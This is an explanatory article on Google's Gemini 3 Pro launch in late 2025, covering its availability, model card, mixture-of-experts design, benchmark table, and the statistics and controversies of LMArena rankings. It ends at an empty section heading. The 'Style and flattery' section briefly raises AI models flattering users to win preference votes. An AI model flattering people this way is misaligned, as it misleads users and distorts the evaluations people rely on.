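# Gemini 3 and Google's return to the AI frontier in late 2025

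## The release and where Google stood before it

Gemini 3 Pro is a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write and carry out tasks. Google released it on 18 November 2025 and added it to Google Search the same day, a first for a new Gemini model. It led most of the published tests of AI ability at the time. Thirteen days after the release, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared an internal "code red" at the company, which makes ChatGPT. Many commentators concluded that Google had overtaken OpenAI, after seeming slower for most of the previous three years. The argument was over which company had the best frontier model, a term for any of the most capable models at a given date.

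### Tokens, reasoning, agents and benchmarks

Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one. A page of English is several hundred tokens. According to *Start building with Gemini 3* (Kilpatrick, 2025), Google charged developers $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for Gemini 3 Pro requests of up to 200,000 tokens. Sending a 100,000-token manuscript and getting 5,000 tokens back cost 26 cents.

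Gemini 3 Pro is a reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. These steps help with a long calculation because each can build on the ones already written down. They also take time and cost money, because they consist of tokens like any other output, so developers try to match the length of the reasoning to the difficulty of the question. OpenAI reported in *GPT‑5.1* (2025), its announcement of a rival model, that the new reasoning version was about twice as fast as the previous one on the quickest ChatGPT tasks and about twice as slow on the slowest.

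An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal or a browser. Google's *Gemini 3 brings upgraded smarts and new capabilities to the Gemini app* gives the example of a user who asks for help booking a mid-size SUV for next week's trip at under $80 a day, "using details from my email". The agent finds the flight in the user's email, compares rental cars on the web and prepares the booking. Google designed it to ask for confirmation before it buys anything. A mistake at any step can spoil all the later ones, so a model that answers single questions well may still be a poor agent.

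A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to compare models. A model's score also depends on the software used to run it. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) reported an earlier Google model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and noted that Google had used "a custom agent setup". This software gave the model its files and ran its code, and the same model could have scored higher or lower with a different setup.

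### From the alarm of 2022 to Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google researchers invented the transformer, the network design underneath modern language models, but OpenAI turned one into a hit with ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022. Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that December that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had "upended the work of numerous groups" to respond. Part of the worry was commercial, since people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have little reason to click on a search advertisement. Pichai later conceded that OpenAI had got there first, saying that Google would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later and that its own "still had a lot of issues at that time" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Google's troubles continued after it released the first Gemini model in December 2023. It had to apologise for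 historically inaccurate images, and AI Overviews, the model-written summaries above ordinary search results, advised people to eat glue and rocks. On 25 March 2025, Google introduced Gemini 2.5 Pro, its first major reasoning model. The model immediately took first place on LMArena, a website where users vote between two anonymous answers, and The Decoder headlined its report on the release, *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, with the claim that Google had "finally caught up".

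By November, Google had been at or near the front for almost eight months, which is easy to forget in accounts of a sudden comeback. By Google's own account, Gemini 2.5 Pro had held the top of LMArena for more than six of those months. But Google never led on every measure. The Decoder pointed out in March that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the AI company Anthropic, still did better on SWE-bench Verified, and programming remained Anthropic's strong suit through the autumn.

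Gemini 3's newest rival from Anthropic before the release was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Nolan (2025) covered in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software* and which came out on 29 September. In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Anthropic called it the best coding model in the world and described it working on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-5.1 on 12 November. This was an update to GPT-5, which many observers had found underwhelming when it debuted in August, and OpenAI promoted the update's warmer tone about as heavily as its intelligence. Goldman (2025), in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*, thought the modest update gave Google a big opportunity.

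Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November, the last rival model to appear before Gemini 3. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that the model's two versions ranked first and second on LMArena's text leaderboard. Google announced the next morning that Gemini 3 Pro had taken the top spot.

### What Google released on 18 November

Gemini 3 Pro came out "in preview", the label Google uses for a model that developers and customers can already use but that it does not yet call finished. (Google has since discontinued this one, still under the preview label.) The announcement, by Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai (2025), in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, listed an unusually long set of places where people could use the model at once:

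- The Gemini app, Google's chatbot, offered it worldwide to anyone who chose "Thinking" from the menu of models. Paying subscribers had higher limits.
- AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers in a conversation written by a model, offered it to subscribers.
- Developers could reach it through AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models and building on them, and through the Gemini API, the interface by which other software calls a model. Companies had Vertex AI, part of Google's cloud business.
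- Antigravity, a programming environment that Google launched the same day, let users hand whole tasks to agents with access to the code editor, the terminal and the browser. Its public preview was free on Windows, macOS and Linux.

Outside products such as the code editor Cursor also had the model. Addy Osmani, a director at Google Cloud AI who worked on the release, gave a personal account of it the following week in *What's New in Gemini 3.0* (Osmani, 2025). He wrote that the "very clear internal goal" was to ship the company's most capable model everywhere on day one.

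"Everywhere" needs some qualification for Search. According to *Google Search with Gemini 3* (Reid, 2025), the model was at first available only to people in the United States who paid for the Google AI Pro or Ultra plans, and they had to select it from a menu. Other American users were to get it "soon". Gemini 3 Pro did not answer ordinary Google queries on 18 November. The booking agent described above was available only to American subscribers to Ultra, the more expensive plan.

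Google also announced Deep Think, a setting that uses more computation on each question to answer harder ones. The scores it published for Deep Think on launch day were higher than the standard model's and included some of the most striking numbers in the announcement, but the public could not try the setting for another sixteen days. Google gave it to safety testers first, saying it was taking extra time for their input, and released it to Ultra subscribers on 4 December. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, attributed its results to "parallel reasoning", in which the model explores several hypotheses at the same time.

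### What Google disclosed about the model, and what it withheld

Most of the technical facts come from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), a short document describing the model's design, training, limits and safety tests. It leaked early on the morning of the release.

According to the card, Google trained Gemini 3 Pro from scratch rather than modifying or fine-tuning an earlier model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, which costs far less than training a new one. Google then built later models in the series, including Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Gemini 3 Pro.

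The model accepts text, images, audio and video, and produces text. It can take in up to 1 million tokens, about 750,000 English words, and produce up to 64,000 tokens. Its knowledge stops at January 2025, ten months before the release, so it relies on a search tool or the user for anything more recent.

In design it is a sparse mixture of experts. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and in an ordinary "dense" model practically all of them take part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of a layer into many parallel blocks, the experts. When a token reaches that layer, a small component, the router, computes a score for each expert, and the token goes only to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up what those experts produce, with more weight on the higher scores, and passes the sum onward. For a token x the output is

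y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x)

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ(x) is the weight from the router, and the sum covers only the experts that received the token. The next such layer has experts and a router of its own, so one token can take a different path from its neighbour in the same sentence. Nobody assigns the experts their subjects. The routing is itself something the model learns in training.

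This design makes a large model less expensive to run. If a layer has 64 experts and sends each token to two of them, for example, each token uses only one thirty-second of the expert parameters in its computation, although the computer must still keep all of them in memory. These numbers are only illustrative, as Google has not published its own. Google says the design separates a model's total capacity from the cost of serving each token. The model can therefore grow and store more without a proportional increase in the cost of every answer.

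Google first pre-trained the model on a broad range of web documents, code, images, audio and video. It then post-trained the model using examples of instructions and responses, human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Some of the reinforcement learning data consisted of multi-step problems and theorem proving, the kind of exercise used to train reasoning models. The training data included public datasets, web pages Google had crawled, licensed material, text generated by other AI systems, and data from users of Google's products, subject to its terms of service and users' settings. Google did all the training on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), AI chips it designs itself.

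Google wrote that the card contained more essential information than its earlier ones. The card still left out the parameter count, the number of experts and how many of them each token uses. Google also did not publish the amount of training data, the proportions of its sources, the number of chips, the total computation or the energy used.

Outsiders have had to guess at the model's size. Osmani called the architecture "trillion-scale", which could mean one trillion parameters or several, but stressed that he was not speaking for Google. The Decoder's *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm, inferred from the results on its knowledge test that the model is comparatively large, similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The inference rests on the tendency of larger models to remember more facts. Anthropic has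 not published the size of Opus 4.1 either, so the comparison does not give a parameter count.

In the model card, Google says little about why Gemini 3 Pro was better than its predecessor. It credits "developments to the model architecture" without describing any. The features it does name were not new. Gemini 1.5 already combined a mixture of experts with a 1-million-token input in February 2024, so the improvement must have come from something Google did not disclose.

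### The three months that followed

Google and its competitors both moved quickly. Two days after the main release, Google added Nano Banana Pro, which makes and edits images. According to Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro*, the company built it on Gemini 3 Pro. In his memo of 1 December, Altman promised a new OpenAI reasoning model for the following week. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo.

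| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro in preview |
| 20 November 2025 | Google releases the image model Nano Banana Pro |
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 1 December 2025 | Sam Altman sends OpenAI's staff the "code red" memo |
| 4 December 2025 | Google opens Deep Think to Ultra subscribers |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |
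| 17 December 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper model |
| 19 February 2026 | Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro |

Gemini 3 Pro was Google's newest Pro model for 93 days, until Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced it. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* places the new model third at release in the research organisation's ranking, which combines many benchmarks. By late 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro had slipped to 38th of 240, and Gemini 3 Pro to 55th. In December 2026 the leading public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

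## The benchmark results Google published

On launch day, Google published a table comparing Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 on 20 benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro came first on 19 and beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 20. The figures below come from the text version of the table on the model's web page, where Google DeepMind also gives the settings for some tests.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
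|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Answer specialists' questions in over a hundred subjects | 37.5% | 21.6% | 13.7% | 26.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.9% | 86.4% | 83.4% | 88.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Find the rule behind a visual puzzle | 31.1% | 4.9% | 13.6% | 17.6% |
| AIME 2025, no tools | Solve problems from a US high-school mathematics contest | 95.0% | 88.0% | 87.0% | 94.0% |
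| MathArena Apex | Solve contest problems that defeated earlier models | 23.4% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| MMMU-Pro | Answer college-level questions about images | 81.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 76.0% |
| Video-MMMU | Learn something from a video and use it | 87.6% | 83.6% | 77.8% | 80.4% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | Find the right button or icon in a screenshot | 72.7% | 11.4% | 36.2% | 3.5% |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Draw conclusions from charts in scientific papers | 81.4% | 69.6% | 68.5% | 69.5% |
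| OmniDocBench 1.5 (error, lower is better) | Turn pictures of documents into text | 0.115 | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.147 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (rating) | Solve problems from programming contests | 2,439 | 1,775 | 1,418 | 2,243 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete tasks by typing commands into a computer | 54.2% | 32.6% | 42.8% | 47.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolve real issues in open-source software | 76.2% | 59.6% | 77.2% | 76.3% |
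| τ2-bench | Serve simulated customers with the help of tools | 85.4% | 54.9% | 84.7% | 80.2% |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine business for a year | $5,478 | $574 | $3,839 | $1,473 |
| FACTS | Be accurate from memory, documents, images and search | 70.5% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 50.8% |
| SimpleQA Verified | Answer short factual questions from memory | 72.1% | 54.5% | 29.3% | 34.9% |
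| MMMLU | Answer exam questions in many languages | 91.8% | 89.5% | 89.1% | 91.0% |
| Global PIQA | Use common sense across 100 languages and cultures | 93.4% | 91.5% | 90.1% | 90.9% |
| MRCR v2, up to 128,000 tokens | Pick out one of eight similar passages in a long text | 77.0% | 58.0% | 47.1% | 61.6% |

### Exam questions, puzzles and long texts

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, which specialists wrote to be too hard for the models of the time. Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5.1 on it by 11 points. Its lead on GPQA Diamond was under 4 points, partly because even the weakest of the four models scored 83.4%, which left less room for a lead. On AIME 2025 it led GPT-5.1 by one point, which is less than a third of a question because the test has only 30 questions. When Artificial Analysis ran AIME itself, GPT-5.1 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 99% to 96%, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence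 With No Spine*.

The result on ARC-AGI-2 attracted more attention. In each puzzle the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Factual knowledge hardly helps. Gemini 3 Pro solved 31.1%, against 17.6% for GPT-5.1 and 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, verified these scores. The best score has since risen to 95%, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro*.

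Gemini 3 Pro scored 23.4% on MathArena Apex, where no other model in the table reached 2%. The organisers chose problems that existing models kept failing, which lowers the scores of those models and probably of their close relatives. A new model can therefore gain ground just by having different weaknesses. A commenter in *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card [pdf]* (2025), a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, made a similar point about Humanity's Last Exam, guessing that scores would have risen even if nobody had released the questions. Still, selection probably doesn't explain all of the rise from 0.5% to 23.4% in one generation.

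Google also claimed that Gemini 3 Pro was the best at understanding images and video. Artificial Analysis (2025) ran its own tests on MMMU-Pro and also ranked Gemini 3 Pro first and GPT-5.1 second.

Results on long texts were more mixed. In the MRCR v2 test, a model reads a long conversation containing eight similar passages and must reproduce a particular one. Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.0% on texts of up to 128,000 tokens but only 26.3% at 1 million, the full length Google advertised. Users could not count on it to find the right passage at that length. The two rivals had no score at 1 million tokens because they could not accept that much text. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro also scored 26.3% at that length.

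### Programming and work as an agent

Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives an agent a goal and a command line, the text window through which programmers control a computer. In one task, which Vals AI reproduces, the agent must train a program to classify Yelp reviews. The program must be under 150 megabytes and at least 62% accurate on reviews the agent has not seen. Gemini 3 Pro completed 54.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.1 completed 47.6%.

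Vending-Bench 2 is a longer test in which the agent orders stock and sets prices for a simulated year, and its score is the money it ends up with. Gemini 3 Pro averaged $5,478, over nine times as much as its predecessor, but Andon Labs, which created the test, estimated that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000. By December 2026, the highest balance that Google DeepMind listed was $16,484, for Gemini 4 Carbon.

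SWE-bench Verified was the one benchmark in the table that Gemini 3 Pro did not lead. It scored 76.2%, behind GPT-5.1 at 76.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2%. The test has 500 problems, so Claude's lead amounts to five of them. If each problem is treated as an independent draw, the standard error of a score near 77% is

√(0.77 × 0.23 / 500) ≈ 0.019

or about 1.9 points. The three models were effectively level. That was still a weaker showing than Gemini 3 Pro's results elsewhere in the table, on a test that many programmers watched closely.

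Other evidence suggests that the table overstated Google's standing in coding. It left out OpenAI's specialised programming models. On launch day, commenters on Hacker News pointed out that one of them, GPT-5.1-Codex, had already scored 57.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 using OpenAI's own agent software. Within days OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and claimed even higher coding scores. The table also omitted SWE-Bench Pro, a more varied set of programming tasks. Google later listed Gemini 3 Pro at 43.3% on it, while OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* gives 50.8% for GPT-5.1.

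### Deep Think's higher scores

Google published three scores for Deep Think, the setting that uses more computation on each question. Hassabis and colleagues report that it reached 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, 93.8% on GPQA Diamond, and 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2 with code execution, which let the model write and run programs while working on a puzzle.

These are not the scores of a better-trained model. In the model card, Google DeepMind describes Deep Think as an optional setting of Gemini 3 Pro that takes effect "at time of inference", that is, while the model is answering. Extra computation can raise a score even if the model learns nothing new. Majority voting is a simple example, though Google has not said that Deep Think works this way. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. If it answers five times independently and goes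 with the majority, the chance that it is right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The model gained 8 points using five times the compute. Voting can also lower accuracy, and a model that is right only 40% of the time drops to 32%.

A fair test of Deep Think therefore needs a rival that also uses a lot of computation on each question. Google's chart of the Deep Think results included GPT-5 Pro, which was missing from the main table. *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (Kellogg, 2025) transcribes the chart, where GPT-5 Pro scored 30.7% on Humanity's Last Exam and 88.4% on GPQA Diamond, about 10 and 5 points behind Deep Think. GPT-5 Pro scored 15.8% on ARC-AGI-2, but that comparison is less direct because only Deep Think could run code. Deep Think also gained 14 points over standard Gemini 3 Pro on that test. Some of the gain came from the extra computation and some perhaps from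 the code, but the published figures do not separate the two. Google's announcement gave no cost per question.

### How a developer's choices change a score

Some Hacker News commenters suspected that Google had compared Gemini 3 with rival models running at weaker settings. Another commenter replied with a quote from Google's evaluation notes, where Google stated that it used scores from high reasoning settings for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 wherever it could find them. Google's notes for later models repeat this policy almost word for word and also describe the rest of its procedure, although details may have differed in November 2025.

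Web search and code execution raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 37.5% to 45.8%. On AIME, code execution raised its score from 95% to 100%, level with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model with web access might find the answers to a public test online, so Google blocked sites that could contain them, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026).

The number of attempts matters just as much. Google normally reports "pass@1", where only one answer to each question counts, and it averages several runs of the smaller tests to reduce the effect of luck. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) adds that "single attempt" rules out majority voting and parallel computation. Google DeepMind's table for Gemini 2.5 Pro lists xAI's Grok 3 at 77.3% on AIME 2025 with a single attempt and 93.3% with multiple attempts. One physics test in the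 2026 Deep Think notes used pass@8, where a question counts as solved if any of eight attempts is right. Under that rule, a model with a 20% chance of solving each question on each independent attempt would score about 83%.

For agents, the software around the model can change who wins. When Google DeepMind published its table for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, it listed these results on Terminal-Bench 2.0:

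| Model | Agent software | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Terminus-2 | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Terminus-2 | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Codex, made by OpenAI | 62.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by 2.9 points when both use Terminus-2, but GPT-5.2 leads by 5.3 when it uses OpenAI's own software, Codex. Using Terminus-2 for both isolates the models better, while the Codex figure is closer to what OpenAI's customers would get. Gemini 3 Pro's score had also risen from 54.2% at launch to 56.9%, with the same agent software named both times.

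The effect can be much larger. On SWE-sweep, a coding benchmark in Google's current tables, Gemini 4 Neon scores 39.0% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 8.3% when each uses its own company's software. When both use the same simple agent, they score 12.8% and 11.6%.

According to its 2026 notes, Google copies the scores its rivals report and runs the test itself when it finds no published result. Copied scores may come from different test conditions, and in a rerun the tester may not know how to get the best out of a competitor's model. ScreenSpot-Pro shows the problem most clearly. Google's table lists GPT-5.1 at 3.5%, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives 64.2%, from figures OpenAI published in December. With that score, Gemini 3 Pro's lead shrinks from 69 points to less than 9. On CharXiv Reasoning, Google's table gives GPT-5.1 69.5%, but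 OpenAI reported 80.3% with Python available, which cuts the lead from 12 points to about 1. The differences did not always favour Google, which gave GPT-5.1 a higher score on MMMLU than OpenAI did.

Google's launch table later changed. Kellogg and a Hacker News user who copied the table on launch day both recorded 80.8% for GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro, almost level with Gemini 3 Pro's 81.0%. By December, Google's page listed GPT-5.1 at 76.0%.

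Google also chose which competing models and tests to include. Kellogg noticed that the main table left out GPT-5 Pro, xAI's Grok models and all Chinese models, but thought that few important benchmarks were missing and took this as a sign of confidence. Google made at least three of the 20 benchmarks: FACTS, SimpleQA Verified and MRCR v2.

Google's table is most convincing as evidence of progress over Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Google could test both models in the same way and the newer one scored higher on every benchmark, often by a wide margin. Differences in test conditions probably don't explain the 11-point lead over GPT-5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, or the result on ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize checked. But they could easily account for leads of a point or less on τ2-bench, MMMLU and AIME. An independent tester would have to run all the models under the same conditions to settle those close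 comparisons.

Because many benchmarks are public, even an independent rerun could not rule out that a model was trained on the questions, deliberately or accidentally. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set of questions to detect this. FACTS also has a private set, and Google DeepMind (2025) put Kaggle, a data science competition site owned by Google, in charge of it.

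## What the LMArena votes measured

LMArena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena, ranks models by users' votes, so there is no answer key for a model to memorise. Hassabis and colleagues mentioned the ranking before any exam result in their announcement, citing a "breakthrough score of 1501 Elo". Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that the ranking influenced how people judged billions of dollars of investment. Prediction markets also use it to settle bets, according to Powerdrill's *Best AI at the End of 2025?* (2025).

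### From a vote to a score

According to Arena's *FAQ*, a user types a prompt and sees answers from two anonymous models. The site reveals the models' names only after the user votes. Votes made after the names are revealed do not count towards the ranking. The site draws a new pair of models for the next vote.

Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face weaker opponents than others. LMArena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each model a score, R, and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

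P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A computer then finds the scores that make the recorded votes as likely as possible. The scale comes from the Elo system used in chess, which the site used at first. Many people still call the scores "Elo".

Gemini 3 Pro had a score of 1,501 at launch and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,451. The formula gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−50/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.75) ≈ 0.57

Excluding ties, users should prefer the newer model in about 57% of comparisons, a smaller difference than the word "breakthrough" suggests. A 100-point lead corresponds to 64%.

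The method can also compare two models that voters have never seen side by side. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, A should beat C about 76% of the time. This works only if a single number can describe each model reasonably well. A model that is excellent at mathematics but writes dull fiction gets one overall score, which depends on how many people ask for each.

Only the differences between scores have meaning. Adding 100 points to every model's score would leave the predictions unchanged, so passing 1,500 had no special significance.

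### How large the lead was and how long it lasted

VentureBeat's *Google unveils Gemini 3 claiming the lead in math* reported that, on launch day, LMArena said Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on all its major boards, including text, vision and web development. Its web development score was 1,487. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.1, was not yet on those boards. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it joined the text board on 19 November, the web development board on 21 November and the vision board on 4 December. Its absence did not matter for the text ranking, where its best version was only eighth in January.

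The closest rival in text was the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, for which xAI had announced a score of 1,483 the day before. Gemini 3 Pro's lead of 18 points implies that users would prefer it about 53% of the time. Such a small lead could be partly luck. On the text board, a model with about 4,000 votes typically has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. If both models had margins that large and their errors were independent, the margin on the difference would be

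√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 points

and the lead would only just exceed it. More votes have since reduced the uncertainty. The scores for November 2026 below come from Arena's text board exactly a year after the release.

| Model | Score at Gemini 3 Pro's launch | Score on 18 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,501 | 1,486 ± 4 |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 1,483 | 1,465 ± 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,451 | 1,445 ± 2 |

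All three scores fell, but Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Grok 4.1 grew slightly, to 21 points, with a margin of error of about 5, so the lead was small but real. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro shrank from 50 points to 41, equivalent to a drop from 57% to 56% of the votes between the two models.

Gemini 3 Pro lost first place in web development much sooner than in text. Claude Opus 4.5 joined the web development board on 26 November, eight days after Gemini 3 Pro, and, according to a community post on Hugging Face, took over the lead. On 11 December, LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2025) ranked Anthropic first with 1,519 ± 13 and Google fourth with 1,482 ± 10. Google's model was effectively tied with the two directly above it but clearly behind the leader.

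LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* still ranked Gemini 3 Pro first in text in mid-January 2026. The model placed between first and fourth in each of seven narrower categories, although versions of Claude Opus 4.5 led four of them. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, joined the text leaderboard on 6 February, and Ríos (2026) reported in *Claude Opus 4.6, leader of the leaderboards* that it was first by the following day. Gemini 3 Pro had led for 80 days. It was fifth on 8 April, according to MUFG Americas' *AI Weekly 4 10 Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026), and 24th of 427 models on 22 November.

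### Private testing before a release

Gemini 3 Pro had a score on the day it came out because companies can test unreleased models on the site under codenames. This practice was already controversial. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used data on 2 million votes and 243 models to argue that private testing favoured a few large developers. A company could test many versions and publish only the best one's score. The paper counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

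This raises scores even if all the versions are equally good. Each score is partly luck, so a company that picks the highest will usually pick a lucky one. To show this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model without telling LMArena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models from other companies or laboratories between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

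In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed much of the study. It pointed out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company can exploit that noise by choosing the best of several scores.

The more important disagreement was over the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and reported its result as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

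A rough calculation supports LMArena on this point. A margin of 10 points either way corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5. The best of 10 equally good versions will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above their true score, and the best of 50 will be 2.25 above it:

- 10 versions: 1.54 × 5 ≈ 8 points
- 50 versions: 2.25 × 5 ≈ 11 points

Eight points would still have been almost half of Gemini 3 Pro's launch lead over Grok 4.1. But this kind of luck disappears as new users vote after the release, and Gemini 3 Pro was still ahead after those votes.

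Private testing also lets a company find out which of its versions arena users like best, and new votes cannot remove that advantage. LMArena considers this a benefit because it thinks a good test should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that developers will choose models that suit the arena over models that are better in general. Their data end in April 2025, which is too early to show how many versions of Gemini 3 Google tried.

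Large developers also get more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them. They also tested how useful the data could be by varying its share in a model's training mixture. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts judged by a language model, so the experiment did not show a gain in human votes. The experiment is still good evidence that a developer can train for the kind of prompt arena users write.

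Both sides had a commercial interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks. LMArena also denied giving anyone special treatment. It said any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models in 2025. Singh and colleagues had found no private models from academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew private testing was available.

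### Style and flattery

Users may also vote for an answer because it looks thorough. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the organisation then running the arena, introduced a correction for answer length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. The correction adds these features to the statistical model, which estimates how much each one helps to win votes. The resulting scores are meant to show how the language models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

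Arena reports that with the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. The correction was standard for ordinary chat by August 2025, so Gemini 3 Pro's first place three months later was probably not due to long, heavily formatted answers.

Flattery is harder to correct for than length or formatting. Users who like being praised may vote for the model that flatters them, and counting words and headings will not detect this. The Decoder reported Google's claim that Gemini 3 avoided flattery, but a high arena score is not evidence for that claim. It is unclear how much flattery affects the scores.

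A wrong answer can also win votes if it is persuasive. Voters often cannot tell which of two confident answers is right when they ask about an unfamiliar subject, and the site does not require them to check. Chemistry Arena, a separate site that uses the same formula for chemistry questions, warns that its rankings reflect "subjective human preferences, not objective correctness".

### What LMArena changed

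In its reply to the study, LMArena promised to mark retired models and to say more clearly that every developer could test several versions. In September 2025 it began labelling the scores of privately tested models "preliminary" until enough people had voted after release. It did not adopt the researchers' main recommendation, which was to publish every score, including those of versions that are never released, so a codenamed model still gets a public score only if its developer releases it.

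LMArena also changed how it filtered and weighted votes. In July 2025 it strengthened its filters for repeated prompts, which removed about 10% of votes, and for prompts that tried to make a model reveal its name. It also began giving less weight to pairings that appeared very often. In September it started removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary conversations with one model that it had turned into comparisons between two. These involved longer and harder prompts than usual. Arena found that users in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. It added corrections for both effects.

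Few LMArena votes test how models handle difficult work. When LMArena introduced a separate ranking for expert-level prompts in November 2025, only 5.5% of all prompts qualified. On easier requests, several models may give good answers, and users then choose between them on tone or clarity. Arena rankings can differ greatly from other measures. OpenAI reported higher scores for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1 on many benchmarks, but in January GPT-5.2's high reasoning setting ranked 16th in text, eight places below the same setting of GPT-5.1.

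The current ranking shows the same pattern. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points, which implies that users would prefer it to the year-old Gemini 3 Pro only about 56% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, was eighth with 1,502, one point behind Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Gemini 3 Pro's first place was good evidence that people slightly preferred its answers in short exchanges, but little evidence that those answers were correct or that the model could finish a long task without going wrong.

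In June 2026 Arena launched Agent Arena to measure long tasks separately. It uses signs such as whether users download the files an agent produces, how often they ask the agent to try again, and whether the agent follows their corrections.

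## Tests run by independent evaluators

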